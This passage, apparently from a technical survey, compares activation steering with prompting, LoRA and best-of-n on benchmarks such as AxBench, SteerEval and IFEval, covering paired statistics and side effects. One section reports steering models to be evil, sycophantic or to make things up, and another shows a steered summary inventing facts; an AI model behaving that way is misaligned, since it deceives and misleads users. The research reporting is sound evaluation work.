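| Method | False statements endorsed (of 400) | Rate | Replies generated per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 160 | 40% | 1 |
| Best prompt | 72 | 18% | 1 |
| Best-of-4 | 60 | 15% | 4 |
| Steering vector | 56 | 14% | 1 |
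| LoRA | 48 | 12% | 1 |
| LoRA with steering vector | 36 | 9% | 1 |

The vector alone scores lower than LoRA, so the developer can't claim that it replaces the best black-box method. It's less certain that LoRA is really better, because its eight-question lead would be statistically significant only if the two methods' results differed on 16 questions or fewer, which is unlikely for methods this different.

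The combined method leads LoRA by 12 questions. Because both answered the same 400, the developer can compare them one question at a time. The combined method avoided 26 endorsements that LoRA made, and made 14 that LoRA avoided. On the other 360 questions the two had the same result, and those questions, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, carry no information about a difference. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 40. If the methods were equally good, each of these would be a coin toss, and the lead would have a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3 questions. This gives

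z = (26 − 14)/√40 ≈ 1.9

which is just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two language models, works out the coin-toss probabilities directly. It gives about an 8% chance of a split at least this uneven between equally good methods.

If the developer ignored the pairing and treated the two results as coming from separate sets of questions, z would be only 1.4 and the evidence would look weaker. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that across 40 pairs of models, a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

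So the test has no clear winner, but it was also too small to find one reliably. If the combined method really is 3 points better, a test of 400 questions would detect this slightly less than half the time. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) notes that researchers often take 80% as the minimum. With d for the share of questions on which the methods differ and δ for the true gap, the number needed is

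n = (1.96·√d + 0.84·√(d − δ²))² / δ²

For d = 0.10 and δ = 0.03, the test needs about 870 questions. If the true gap is 2 points, it needs about 1,960. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests calculating the smallest gap a test can detect before deciding whether to run it. With 400 questions and the same d, the smallest detectable gap is about 4.4 points.

The developer should run a new test with 870 fresh questions rather than add 470 to the original set and test again, because two chances to pass the threshold would raise the risk of a false positive from 5% to more than 8%. Each question should also concern a different claim, because McNemar's test treats the questions as independent. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) had five pairs of results for each task, so it also reports how many whole tasks improved or got worse. Each method was trained only once, so a second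 training run would show how much of the gap depends on chance in training.

The new test should also include LoRA with the best prompt, the black-box combination that the developer has not yet tried.

The developer can still use the combined method in the meantime. It has the lowest measured rate, stays within the limits and adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer. Choosing it as a best guess requires less evidence than publishing a claim that white-box access improved on finetuning.

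### Signs of an unfair result

The removal of broken answers is an easily missed warning sign in a published comparison. In Raj's open-ended test, some steered models wrote until they hit the length limit, even on a second attempt with a higher limit. Raj excluded 12 of 288 sets of answers for this reason, all from one model, and reported the number. A user of that model would still have received those answers, so a comparison between methods should count them as failures.

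| Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The reported score comes from the questions used for tuning | Run the fixed setting once on fresh questions |
| One side had many settings to choose from and the other had one | Give both sides the same number of trials and the same practice questions |
| The best setting is at the edge of the range searched | Widen the range and tune again |
| Gains come from one setting and side effects from another | Report both at the same setting |
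| A baseline does worse than the unchanged model | Repair the baseline before comparing anything with it |
| Control vectors do nearly as well as the real one | Stop crediting the direction, and look for a simpler explanation |
| The test uses the same answer letters as the training examples | Reassign the letters, or score free-text replies |
| People and the judge disagree more about one method's replies | Have people score the questions that decide the result |
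| The combined method has two components and its rival has one | Add a second black-box component to the rival |
| The report omits computing costs, data or help from a stronger model | List them for every method, including the cost of tuning |

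## Making a model mention a given concept: the AxBench comparisons

AxBench is the most-studied comparison of white-box and black-box methods. It tests whether a method can make a model mention a given concept while still answering the user's request. When Wu and colleagues released the benchmark in January 2025, comparisons of this kind were small. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues had tested interpretability methods as ways to control models in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024). Wu and colleagues cite that work as evidence that steering involves a trade-off between control and a model's abilities, but they also list it among evaluations that cover only a few tasks.

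### How the benchmark works

The concepts are short descriptions, such as "terms related to apple trees", from a public list of automatically generated labels for SAE features in Google's Gemma-2 models. Wu and colleagues drew 500 labels for each of four layers: layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model (2B), and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model (9B).

For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that mention it and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers, for a total of 144 examples. The test uses ten requests per concept from AlpacaEval, a general collection of instructions. The model replies with up to 128 tokens. The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's ratings for concept, relevance and fluency.

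Wu and colleagues sampled the requests at random, so the concept usually has nothing to do with the request. For example, the model might have to mention apple trees while explaining how to sort a list. Xu and colleagues criticise AxBench for this, and for relying on SAE labels, which are often very specific and aren't organised by subject or generality. Few developers want a model to insert unrelated topics, so AxBench is better for measuring how much control a method gives than how useful that control is.

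### The original results

The steering scores below are averages over the four settings. The detection scores (AUROC) come from a separate task, in which each method had to recognise whether a text contained the concept. AUROC is the chance that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
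|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, feature with the concept's label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature that detects the concept best | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained on the example answers | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Prompting's lead came almost entirely from the larger model. On the 2B model, prompting and LoReFT both averaged 0.71. On the 9B model, prompting rose to 1.07 and LoReFT only to 0.77.

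The scores in the bottom half of the table are even worse than they look, because an unsteered model doesn't score zero. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured unsteered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 50 AxBench concepts and got scores between 0.159 and 0.169, presumably because some labels describe things that turn up in ordinary answers. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but SAE steering, at 0.165, seems to have done about as well as no steering. The linear probe and the trained vector probably did worse than no steering.

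The methods ranked very differently on detection. Difference-in-means came first, though its lead over the probe and ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant. The probe was nearly the best detector but nearly the worst at steering. As with SAE features, a direction that detects a concept well may still be poor at making the model write about it.

The detection result is only weak evidence for white-box methods. Difference-in-means learned from 144 labelled examples and gave a continuous score. The prompted detector was the LLM judge, which had no examples and could answer only 0, 1 or 2, so it produced many ties. A simple classifier that counts words reached 0.914, which suggests the task was fairly easy.

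### Later methods that overtook the prompt

Some of the poor steering scores came from poor training. The last row of the table shows a single vector that Wu and colleagues trained to make the example answers more likely, which scored 0.072 at layer 10 of the 2B model. When Wu, Yu and colleagues varied the steering strength during training, the same kind of vector reached 0.663. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained the strength together with the direction and got 0.736, slightly above the prompt's 0.698. All three versions add one fixed vector at every token, so the tenfold improvement came from the training. On the 9B model, the best of the three scored 0.821, far below the prompt's 1.075.

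More elaborate methods have since done better, mostly at layer 20. Wu, Yu and colleagues improved LoReFT with their preference objective, RePS. HyperSteer, by Sun and colleagues, generates a vector from a description of the concept. The all-layer version of PSR, by Heyman and Vandeputte, imitates a prompt's effect on the activations.

The highest scores belong to FLAS, which Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Steering Vector*. Like HyperSteer, it uses a network trained on about 16,000 concepts. The network v reads a description c of the concept and the current activation h, and proposes a change. FLAS makes part of that change, gives the result back to the network and repeats:

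h_new = h + (T/N)·v(h, t, c)

N is the number of steps, t is how far the process has got, and T acts as the steering strength. Jin and colleagues used three steps and a T of 2 for every concept, so each step adds two-thirds of the proposed change. Using one step instead of three lowered the score on new concepts from 1.015 to 0.837 on the 2B model.

| Method | Released | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 |
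|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | January 2025 | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT, original training | January 2025 | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoReFT trained with RePS | May 2025 | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| HyperSteer | June 2025 | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| All-layer PSR | May 2026 | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | May 2026 | 1.025 | 1.185 |

The figures for HyperSteer and FLAS are for concepts they had seen in training, combined with new requests. On concepts they hadn't seen, HyperSteer fell to 0.608 on the smaller model and 0.934 on the larger one, below the prompt's 0.762 and 1.091 on the same concepts. FLAS did much better, scoring 1.015 and 1.113. Its lead over the prompt is clear on the smaller model, but on the larger one it is only 0.022. That is weak evidence that FLAS is better, given that the 95% interval for its score on the smaller model extends about 0.046 either way.

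FLAS is white-box under the plain definition because it edits activations, but it resembles a prompt in many ways. It takes a written description of the concept, which the model's first layers process like any other text. When Jin and colleagues cut the connection between this description and the activations, the score dropped to 0.109. FLAS is perhaps best understood as a trained second channel for instructions, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret the model's internals.

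### More concept, less relevance

Heyman and Vandeputte broke PSR's scores down by rating. Their prompt scores differ slightly from those in the table above.

| Model and method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompt | 0.719 | 1.760 | 1.072 | 0.720 |
| 2B, all-layer PSR | 1.064 | 1.427 | 1.042 | 0.871 |
| 9B, prompt | 1.055 | 1.858 | 1.132 | 1.054 |
| 9B, all-layer PSR | 1.202 | 1.743 | 1.096 | 1.120 |

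PSR's only advantage is that it makes the concept appear more often or more clearly. Relevance fell a lot on the 2B model but only about a third as much on the 9B model, so the 9B improvement is more convincing even though the combined score rose less.

This trade raises the harmonic mean because the concept rating is usually the lowest of the three, and raising the lowest rating helps most. A developer who needs the concept in every answer would choose PSR, but one who mainly wants good answers with an occasional mention might prefer the prompt. A stronger prompt might make the same trade, which would be easy to test with classifier-free guidance, a method that exaggerates the effect of an instruction.

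Fluency ratings average only about 1.1 out of 2 even for prompted answers, so the judge seems to give most answers a 1. An answer with full marks for concept and relevance but a 1 for fluency scores 1.5 overall. In practice, the highest score is therefore closer to 1.5 than 2, and the leading methods have less room for improvement than a maximum of 2 would imply.

### The rebuttal on behalf of SAEs

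Wu and colleagues acknowledged that bad labels could explain part of the SAE's poor result. The automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. If a feature's label is wrong, steering with that feature can't produce the concept the judge scores. The trained methods don't have this problem because they learn from answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to fit the label.

Selecting features by their effect on the output, as *SAEs Are Good for Steering* does, makes SAE steering much more effective. Bao and colleagues quote that paper's score on the 9B model as 0.546, compared with the original score of 0.191.

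*Steering LLMs?*, a May 2026 rebuttal by Jørgensen and Hansen, replaces the labels altogether. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of tokens in each post that activated the feature, then found the tag that this share predicted best. They discarded rare tags and features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They then steered the 9B model with each of these features on 20 requests, trying 20 strengths and testing the chosen strength only on requests they hadn't used to choose it.

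On several forums, the average came close to LoRA's original score of about 0.6. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features and kept the features' old labels, they got roughly the same poor result as Wu and colleagues, so the difference didn't come from their test set-up. The features their procedure selected also steered better than random ones when both sets kept their old labels. These results are good evidence that the original test underestimated how well SAEs can steer.

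The comparison with LoRA is much weaker, because the concepts changed along with the features and labels. Many of the new concepts are everyday topics, and prompting also scored higher on them than on the original concepts. LoRA would probably have scored higher on them too, but its score comes from the original concepts.

The procedure also starts with the features and finds a concept that each one controls, whereas a developer starts with a concept, and the SAE may not have a good feature for it. Keeping the 50 best matches shows what SAEs can do when someone is free to pick the task, which is useful to know but is not what AxBench measures.

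The paper's full title says that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", but according to its list of contributions, SAE steering is still not fully competitive with prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as a form of controlled damage to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

### Are the wins over prompting fair?

HyperSteer, PSR and FLAS all score higher than the prompt, but none has been compared with a strong prompt. Their papers take the prompt's score from earlier work, which used one untuned prompt per concept. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the wording matters, because it retested 23 methods under one protocol, including two kinds of prompt. On the 2B model, prompts that a language model had written for each concept raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered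 relevance by 0.11, while a fixed template raised the concept rating by 0.77 and lowered relevance by 0.30. Given that much difference between two untuned prompts, the best of 14 prompts could well overcome PSR's lead of 0.045 on the 9B model. FLAS's lead of 0.294 on the 2B model would be much harder to overcome.

The trained methods also had more data than the prompt. PSR learned from 72 example answers per concept, none of which were in the prompt. A fair prompt could have included the best few as worked examples. HyperSteer and FLAS had far more data still, with 72 examples for each of 16,000 concepts, or over a million answers. Jin and colleagues found that FLAS overtook the prompt only when trained on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts.

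A developer could also use this data for a black-box method, by putting each concept's description in the prompt and finetuning a single LoRA adapter on the same million answers. This would teach the model to follow this type of instruction better, and the adapter, like FLAS, would work on new concepts without further training. Jin and colleagues compared FLAS with finetuning on one concept at a time, so their results can't separate the benefit of editing activations from the benefit of training on thousands of concepts.

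The original LoRA baseline also seemed poorly tuned, and a later result supports this. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained LoRA on the same 500 concepts for the 2B model at four learning rates, choosing the rate for each concept based on results for the other 499. LoRA scored 0.914, compared with 0.641 in the original study. The answers were half as long and the requests were different, so this score can't go in the table above, but it suggests that a well-tuned LoRA would be competitive with PSR. In the retest by Yang and colleagues, LoRA raised the 2B model's concept rating by 1.08, more than either prompt did, though it lowered relevance as much as the fixed template did.

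GPT-4o-mini both wrote the training answers and served as the judge, so trained methods may have learned a style that the judge scores highly. When Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the training answers and kept GPT-4o-mini as the judge, all-layer PSR still had a higher combined score than prompting. Its lead therefore doesn't seem to depend on imitating the judge's writing.

None of these comparisons includes best-of-n, although the task suits it unusually well. Suppose that half of the prompted answers on the 2B model mention the concept and score 1.5, while the rest leave it out and score 0, for an average of 0.75, which is close to the real figure. If the model wrote four answers and a selector picked one that mentions the concept, 94% of requests would get a good answer and the average would rise to about 1.4. The true gain would be smaller, because the model will fail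 every time on some combinations of concept and request. A good selector should be easy to build, since even counting words detects these concepts quite well. For a fair comparison, the steered model would also need four attempts, and it might gain less because its answers already mention the concept more often.

The difference-in-means vector could act as the selector, choosing among the prompted answers. It was the best detector in the original study and needs far less computing than a second language model. This would combine prompting with detection, the task white-box methods did best in AxBench, and would use the model's internals without editing them.

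### What the score leaves out

AxBench's three ratings cover only the answer to the test request. Yang and colleagues added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, and averaged 11 kinds of damage into one figure. On both Gemma models, no activation method made the concept more prominent than prompting did without doing more damage. Methods that learn from example answers generally achieved a better balance between prominence and damage than those that compute a direction from averages or take one from an SAE.

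This doesn't show that prompting is better. PSR reached levels of concept expression that the prompt didn't, but did more damage in doing so, so the choice again depends on what the developer needs. The average also weights all 11 kinds of damage equally, though few developers would care about them equally.

Yang and colleagues also tested requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using the 2B model and 50 concepts. The table first shows how much the concept rating rose and how much relevance fell on English requests. It then shows what share of the improvement in the combined score remained in the other languages.

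| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Share kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 92% |
| All-layer PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 57% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 43% |

Here FLAS did worse than PSR on all three measures, although it scored much higher than PSR in the methods' own papers. The retest may be unfair to FLAS, because Yang and colleagues seem to have trained it on only 500 concepts, well below the number at which it began to outperform prompting. This limit did not hurt PSR and LoRA, which learn each concept separately. With most methods, the model still mentioned the concept in the other languages, and scores fell mainly because its answers were less relevant and less fluent.

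Bao and colleagues measured how much steering damages a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, by giving it school mathematics problems while steering it to mention a concept. The model solved 97% of the problems without steering, 93% with a prompt, 79% with a vector that edits only four tokens of the user's message, and 7% with a vector applied at every token. On multiple-choice questions, its accuracy was 74% without steering, 64% with the prompt, 59% with the four-token vector, and 39% with the every-token vector. A developer would not have expected this from AxBench scores alone, because the every-token vector scored 0.98 there, not far below the prompt's 1.06.

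### Larger models

The four-token vector is one of the few white-box methods that outscored prompting on AxBench with a model larger than 9B, scoring 1.102 against 1.060 on Qwen2.5-32B. Bao and colleagues tested only 100 concepts at this size. If the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of about 0.8 and each method has 1,000 answers, the gap of 0.042 is only slightly larger than its standard error. On the mathematics problems, where the input was about 1,000 tokens long, prompting was much better at bringing in the concept without making the answer worse, scoring 1.47 against the vector's 1.08.

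Within the Gemma-2 family, most white-box methods did worse relative to prompting as the model grew. FLAS's lead on familiar concepts shrank from 0.294 on the 2B model to 0.110 on the 9B, and PSR's from 0.140 to 0.045. LoReFT trained with RePS went from 0.074 ahead to 0.318 behind, and the four-token vector from 0.105 ahead to 0.170 behind. Only HyperSteer's lead grew, from 0.011 to 0.016. Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested RePS on the 12B and 27B Gemma-3 models, and say that overall it narrows the gap with prompting.

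The most likely explanation is that larger models follow instructions better. Sun and colleagues list the weak instruction-following of small Gemma models as a limitation of their results. The four-token vector's performance recovered on Qwen, which is a reason not to extrapolate the trend too confidently, although that result involves a different family of models and a different set of concepts. All the models in these comparisons are far smaller than the leading assistants of 2026, so prompting will probably be harder to beat on those assistants than it was on Gemma-2.

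## Traits, formats, summaries and social bias

Researchers have also compared steering with prompting on more ordinary goals than AxBench's, such as giving a model a personality trait, making it follow a format, changing the tone of a summary and reducing social bias. None of these comparisons includes finetuning or best-of-n, so where steering wins, it has beaten only a prompt, usually an untuned one.

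### Broad and detailed targets

Xu and colleagues tested whether steering works equally well for broad and detailed targets in SteerEval, a benchmark from March 2026. It covers language features, personality and sentiment, each at three levels of detail. A broad target specifies only what to express, such as enthusiasm. A medium one also specifies how, for example with celebratory emphasis. A detailed one requires a specific piece of text, such as "hooray". Each level of each domain has eight targets, and each target comes with 70 pairs of good and bad answers for training, five for choosing the steering strength and 30 for the test.

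An LLM judge gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 4, for how well it expressed the target, how well it followed the user's instruction, and how fluent it was. The table gives the harmonic mean of these ratings, averaged over the three domains and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Method | Broad | Medium | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
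| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference-in-means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

On broad targets, both steering methods did about as well as the plain prompt. The prompt with examples did better, except on Gemma-2-9B, where steering tied with it. On detailed targets, steering did far worse, and difference-in-means rarely produced the required text.

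Even the tie on broad targets involved a trade-off that also appeared in AxBench. On Gemma-2-9B, difference-in-means was rated higher on average than the plain prompt for expressing the target (3.02 against 2.66) but lower for following the user's instruction (3.50 against 3.87).

A likely reason steering fails on detailed targets is that a fixed vector pushes the model in the same direction at every token. That suits a tone that runs through the whole answer, but "hooray" has to appear once, in a sensible place, and a constant push can't be limited to that place. Xu and colleagues found that the rating for the target often stayed low even when steering was strong enough to damage the rest of the answer.

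Steering doesn't always do well on broad targets, though. In a fourth domain, reasoning patterns, a broad target might be to draw conclusions strictly from the stated premises. On broad targets in this domain, the plain prompt averaged 3.26, the RePS vector 2.24 and difference-in-means 1.82. Steering seems to be better at changing how an answer sounds than how the model works it out.

The setup favoured steering, which learned from 70 pairs of answers per target, while the prompt contained at most three. Only steering had a tuned setting, though it was chosen using only five questions. More examples probably wouldn't have helped the prompt much. When Xu and colleagues tried up to 16, the first few brought most of the benefit on broad and medium targets, and further examples sometimes made the results on detailed targets worse. Steering used a single fixed layer in each model, so a search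 over layers might have improved it, but it would need a very large improvement to match prompting on detailed targets.

### Personality traits

Personality was one of steering's better domains in SteerEval. At the medium level of detail, the RePS vector averaged 3.31 and the plain prompt 3.02. Heyman and Vandeputte got stronger results with PSR, their method that imitates a prompt's effect on the activations.

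Heyman and Vandeputte tested three traits: being evil, being sycophantic and making things up. For each trait, the model answered 20 questions ten times each, and an LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They then adjusted the strength of each steering method to estimate its trait score at the same coherence as the prompted answers. The table shows averages over the three traits.

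| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

All-layer PSR scored higher than the prompt on all three models, but by only 1.0 and 0.7 points on the Llama models. With 20 questions per trait, gaps that small could easily be chance. The 12-point lead on Qwen is much more convincing, though a better prompt might reduce it, because Heyman and Vandeputte tuned the steering strength but not the wording of the instructions.

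The table also helps explain why simple steering vectors do so badly. Training the vector instead of averaging activations added 14 to 29 points. Steering at every layer then added another 35 to 41 points, even without PSR's gate, which varies the steering strength from token to token. The number of layers seems to matter more than training. Heyman and Vandeputte didn't test difference-in-means at every layer, so it's unclear how much of the final score depends on training.

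Matching the methods on coherence greatly affected the comparison. If Heyman and Vandeputte had allowed coherence to fall to 80, difference-in-means would have scored 74.8 on Qwen and appeared to beat the prompt's 71.6, although its answers were less coherent. All-layer PSR scored between 96.8 and 99.2 at a coherence of 80. The prompt has no score at that coherence because it had no strength setting.

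Developers normally want to suppress all three traits. The experiment measured how well each method could bring them out, which is useful for studying misbehaviour. A method that makes a model more sycophantic won't necessarily make it less so when reversed, so the hypothetical developer would need to test the reversed method separately.

### Formats

Heyman and Vandeputte also tested PSR on IFEval, a set of instructions such as writing without commas or putting the answer in quotation marks. The test covered 12 types of formatting instruction and instructions to answer in one of 14 languages. A program checked whether each answer complied, so the main result doesn't depend on an LLM judge. The table gives the percentage of answers that complied. All the steering methods in it were trained to make correctly formatted replies more probable.

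| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Fixed vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| PSR, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt with fixed vector | 78.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 91.5 |
| Prompt with one-layer PSR | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

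Used alone, steering didn't consistently beat the prompt, and on Gemma-2-9B it did much worse. Part of the reason is again the level of detail. Five of the 12 instruction types include something that varies, such as the number of sections or bullet points, and a single direction for "divide the answer into sections" can't specify how many. Without those five types, all-layer PSR beat the prompt by 5 to 11 points on three of the four models, but still trailed it by 7 on Gemma-2-9B.

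Adding one-layer PSR to the prompt raised compliance by 17, 16, 24 and 7 points, eliminating about half to two-thirds of the prompt's failures in each case. The gain was smallest on the model that already followed the prompt best, so the benefit might be modest on a leading assistant.

Open Philanthropy was right to ask for tests of combined methods. The fixed vector alone had almost no effect on three of the four models, but adding it to the prompt raised compliance on all four by 6 to 16 points.

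The combination with PSR reduced coherence by 2.4, 4.1, 6.0 and 0.2 points on a scale of 100. Some of this drop may come from more answers following the instructions, because strange formats can make text look less coherent. On Phi-3-mini, the prompt alone had already lowered coherence from 92.4 to 84.6. Comparing coherence only among the answers that comply could help separate this effect from other causes of the drop.

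Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the steering strength at 1 instead of tuning it, so steering had less of an advantage here than in the trait experiment. But steering still had training examples, which the prompt did not. These were replies to the full instruction that had passed the format check. Heyman and Vandeputte removed the less coherent replies where enough others remained.

### Summaries

Formatting is easy to check, but a change of tone can introduce errors that are easy to miss. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) studied this by trying to control the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries written by 13 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarized chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers.

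The white-box method was difference-in-means, mostly computed from 100 pairs of contrasting texts for each property and applied at strengths from −5 to 5. The prompts added a short phrase, such as "emphasizing positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints", to the request for a summary. Most tests used 250 documents per setting.

On the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters), news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. The positive prompt raised this to 0.27, and steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. The prompt and steering at strength 1 were about equally good at making summaries simpler, but the prompt was better at making them more complex. On larger models, prompting and steering gave similar control overall, because prompting improved more with size.

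Steering had its strongest effects at settings that also seriously damaged the output. Braun and colleagues steered summaries towards simpler language and had an LLM judge rate their faithfulness to the source from 0 to 1. Faithfulness was 0.93 without steering, 0.92 at strength 1, 0.84 at strength 1.5 and 0.69 at strength 2. Fluency fell more, from 0.98 to 0.45. As steering strength increased, the model first invented facts that fitted the desired tone, then began repeating words. Sentiment steering led to more invented facts than readability steering.

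In one example, the model summarised a news article about the airline Finnair after the MH17 disaster. The unsteered summary said that people on social media had criticised the airline, but with steering towards positive sentiment at strength 1.5, it said that they had praised it. The steered sentence is fluent and has the intended tone, so a test of sentiment and fluency would count it as a success.

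Prompting hardly affected quality. Braun and colleagues describe its control as weaker, but weaker control isn't always a disadvantage. A truthful summary of an air disaster can only be so positive, so beyond a certain point a higher sentiment score probably indicates an error. The prompts were also short and untuned, and stronger wording might have had a larger effect.

Combining prompting and steering worked best, mainly because it allowed weaker steering. On Gemma 3 12B, a prompt with steering at strength 0.5 moved the average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction. Steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same result. Above strength 1, the combination could damage quality more than steering alone did, so a developer who adds a prompt should reduce the steering strength.

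Toxicity was harder to control. Steering alone produced toxic summaries only at strengths that badly degraded the text, and the output was often just a string of toxic words. On Llama-3.2-3B, only the combination raised toxicity strongly at moderate strengths. Braun and colleagues attribute the difficulty to safety training.

They also tried switching the vector off whenever an activation already resembled the positive examples. This reduced the damage but also weakened the control, so lowering the vector's strength may work almost as well.

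### Social bias and feature steering

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was one of the first systematic tests of steering with SAE features. A few months earlier, Anthropic had made its model Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the Golden Gate Bridge by turning up one feature. The new study tested whether the same technique could reduce social bias without making the model less capable.

The researchers chose 29 features related to bias and politics. They first tried steering factors between −20 and 20 and measured accuracy on general-knowledge questions. For all 29 features, accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range, so the researchers looked for useful effects within it.

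Some features behaved as their labels suggested. Turning up one about opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-abortion answers to multiple-choice questions by 50 percentage points. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by about 22 points, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 4 points. Turning up a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Anthropic pointed out that the labels describe the texts in which a feature is active, which may be a poor guide to its effect on the output.

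The most encouraging results came from two features, one for neutrality and one for presenting multiple perspectives. Turning up either tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a standard set of questions about stereotypes. At a factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, though overall bias fell by only about 3%. That feature didn't reduce accuracy on the same questions, while the neutrality feature reduced it slightly. Some of the apparent benefit may be luck, because these features stood out among 29 that the researchers tested on the same questions.

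Anthropic also ran a small comparison with prompting, reported in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024). It used five instructions about abortion and five about immigration, each giving the model a political view. Depending on the abortion instruction, the share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 13% to 83%, a wider range than the abortion feature produced. Prompting also had side effects, as the share of anti-immigration answers varied from 16% to 51% across the abortion prompts. The effects of prompts weren't perfectly predictable either, since the "strongly" anti-abortion prompt produced fewer anti-abortion answers than the "generally" anti-abortion one. Durmus et al. concluded that neither method was clearly better.

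However, this comparison covered only political opinions. No prompt was tested on BBQ, even though "do not rely on stereotypes" is an obvious instruction to try. The neutrality result is therefore evidence that steering can reduce bias, but not that it does so better than prompting.

Later work has mostly added reasons for caution. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) re-examined feature extraction and steering, and its title points to the same problem with labels. In the tests by Siu and colleagues, steering reduced bias only modestly on Qwen-2.5-7B. The next section covers a more practical case, bias in hiring decisions.

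*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison between feature steering and prompting, but for everyday styles instead of bias. It tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that takes a description such as "be funny" and automatically chooses SAE features and their values. The study used 14 goals and asked two Llama models to explain their reasoning on 171 multiple-choice knowledge questions. An LLM judge scored behaviour and coherence on scales up to 5.

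| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no change | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 53% |
| 70B, no change | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79% |

Auto Steer changed the style more than the prompt did, but it also reduced accuracy substantially. In the worst case, steering the 8B model to be educational and accessible cut its accuracy from 66% to 25%, about the same as guessing randomly among four options. Some of the drop came from answers with no valid final choice, which Sprejer and colleagues rightly counted as wrong. Accuracy fell less for styles that suit exam questions, such as concise or diplomatic ones.

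The experiment tested neither method at its best. The prompt barely changed the 70B model's behaviour, which suggests that adding the goal to the question was too weak. Auto Steer chose its own feature values, and Sprejer and colleagues didn't look for a gentler setting, which Anthropic's results suggest might have kept more of the accuracy. The experiment is good evidence against using this tool with its default settings, but weaker evidence that all feature steering does this much damage.

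### Why the results differ

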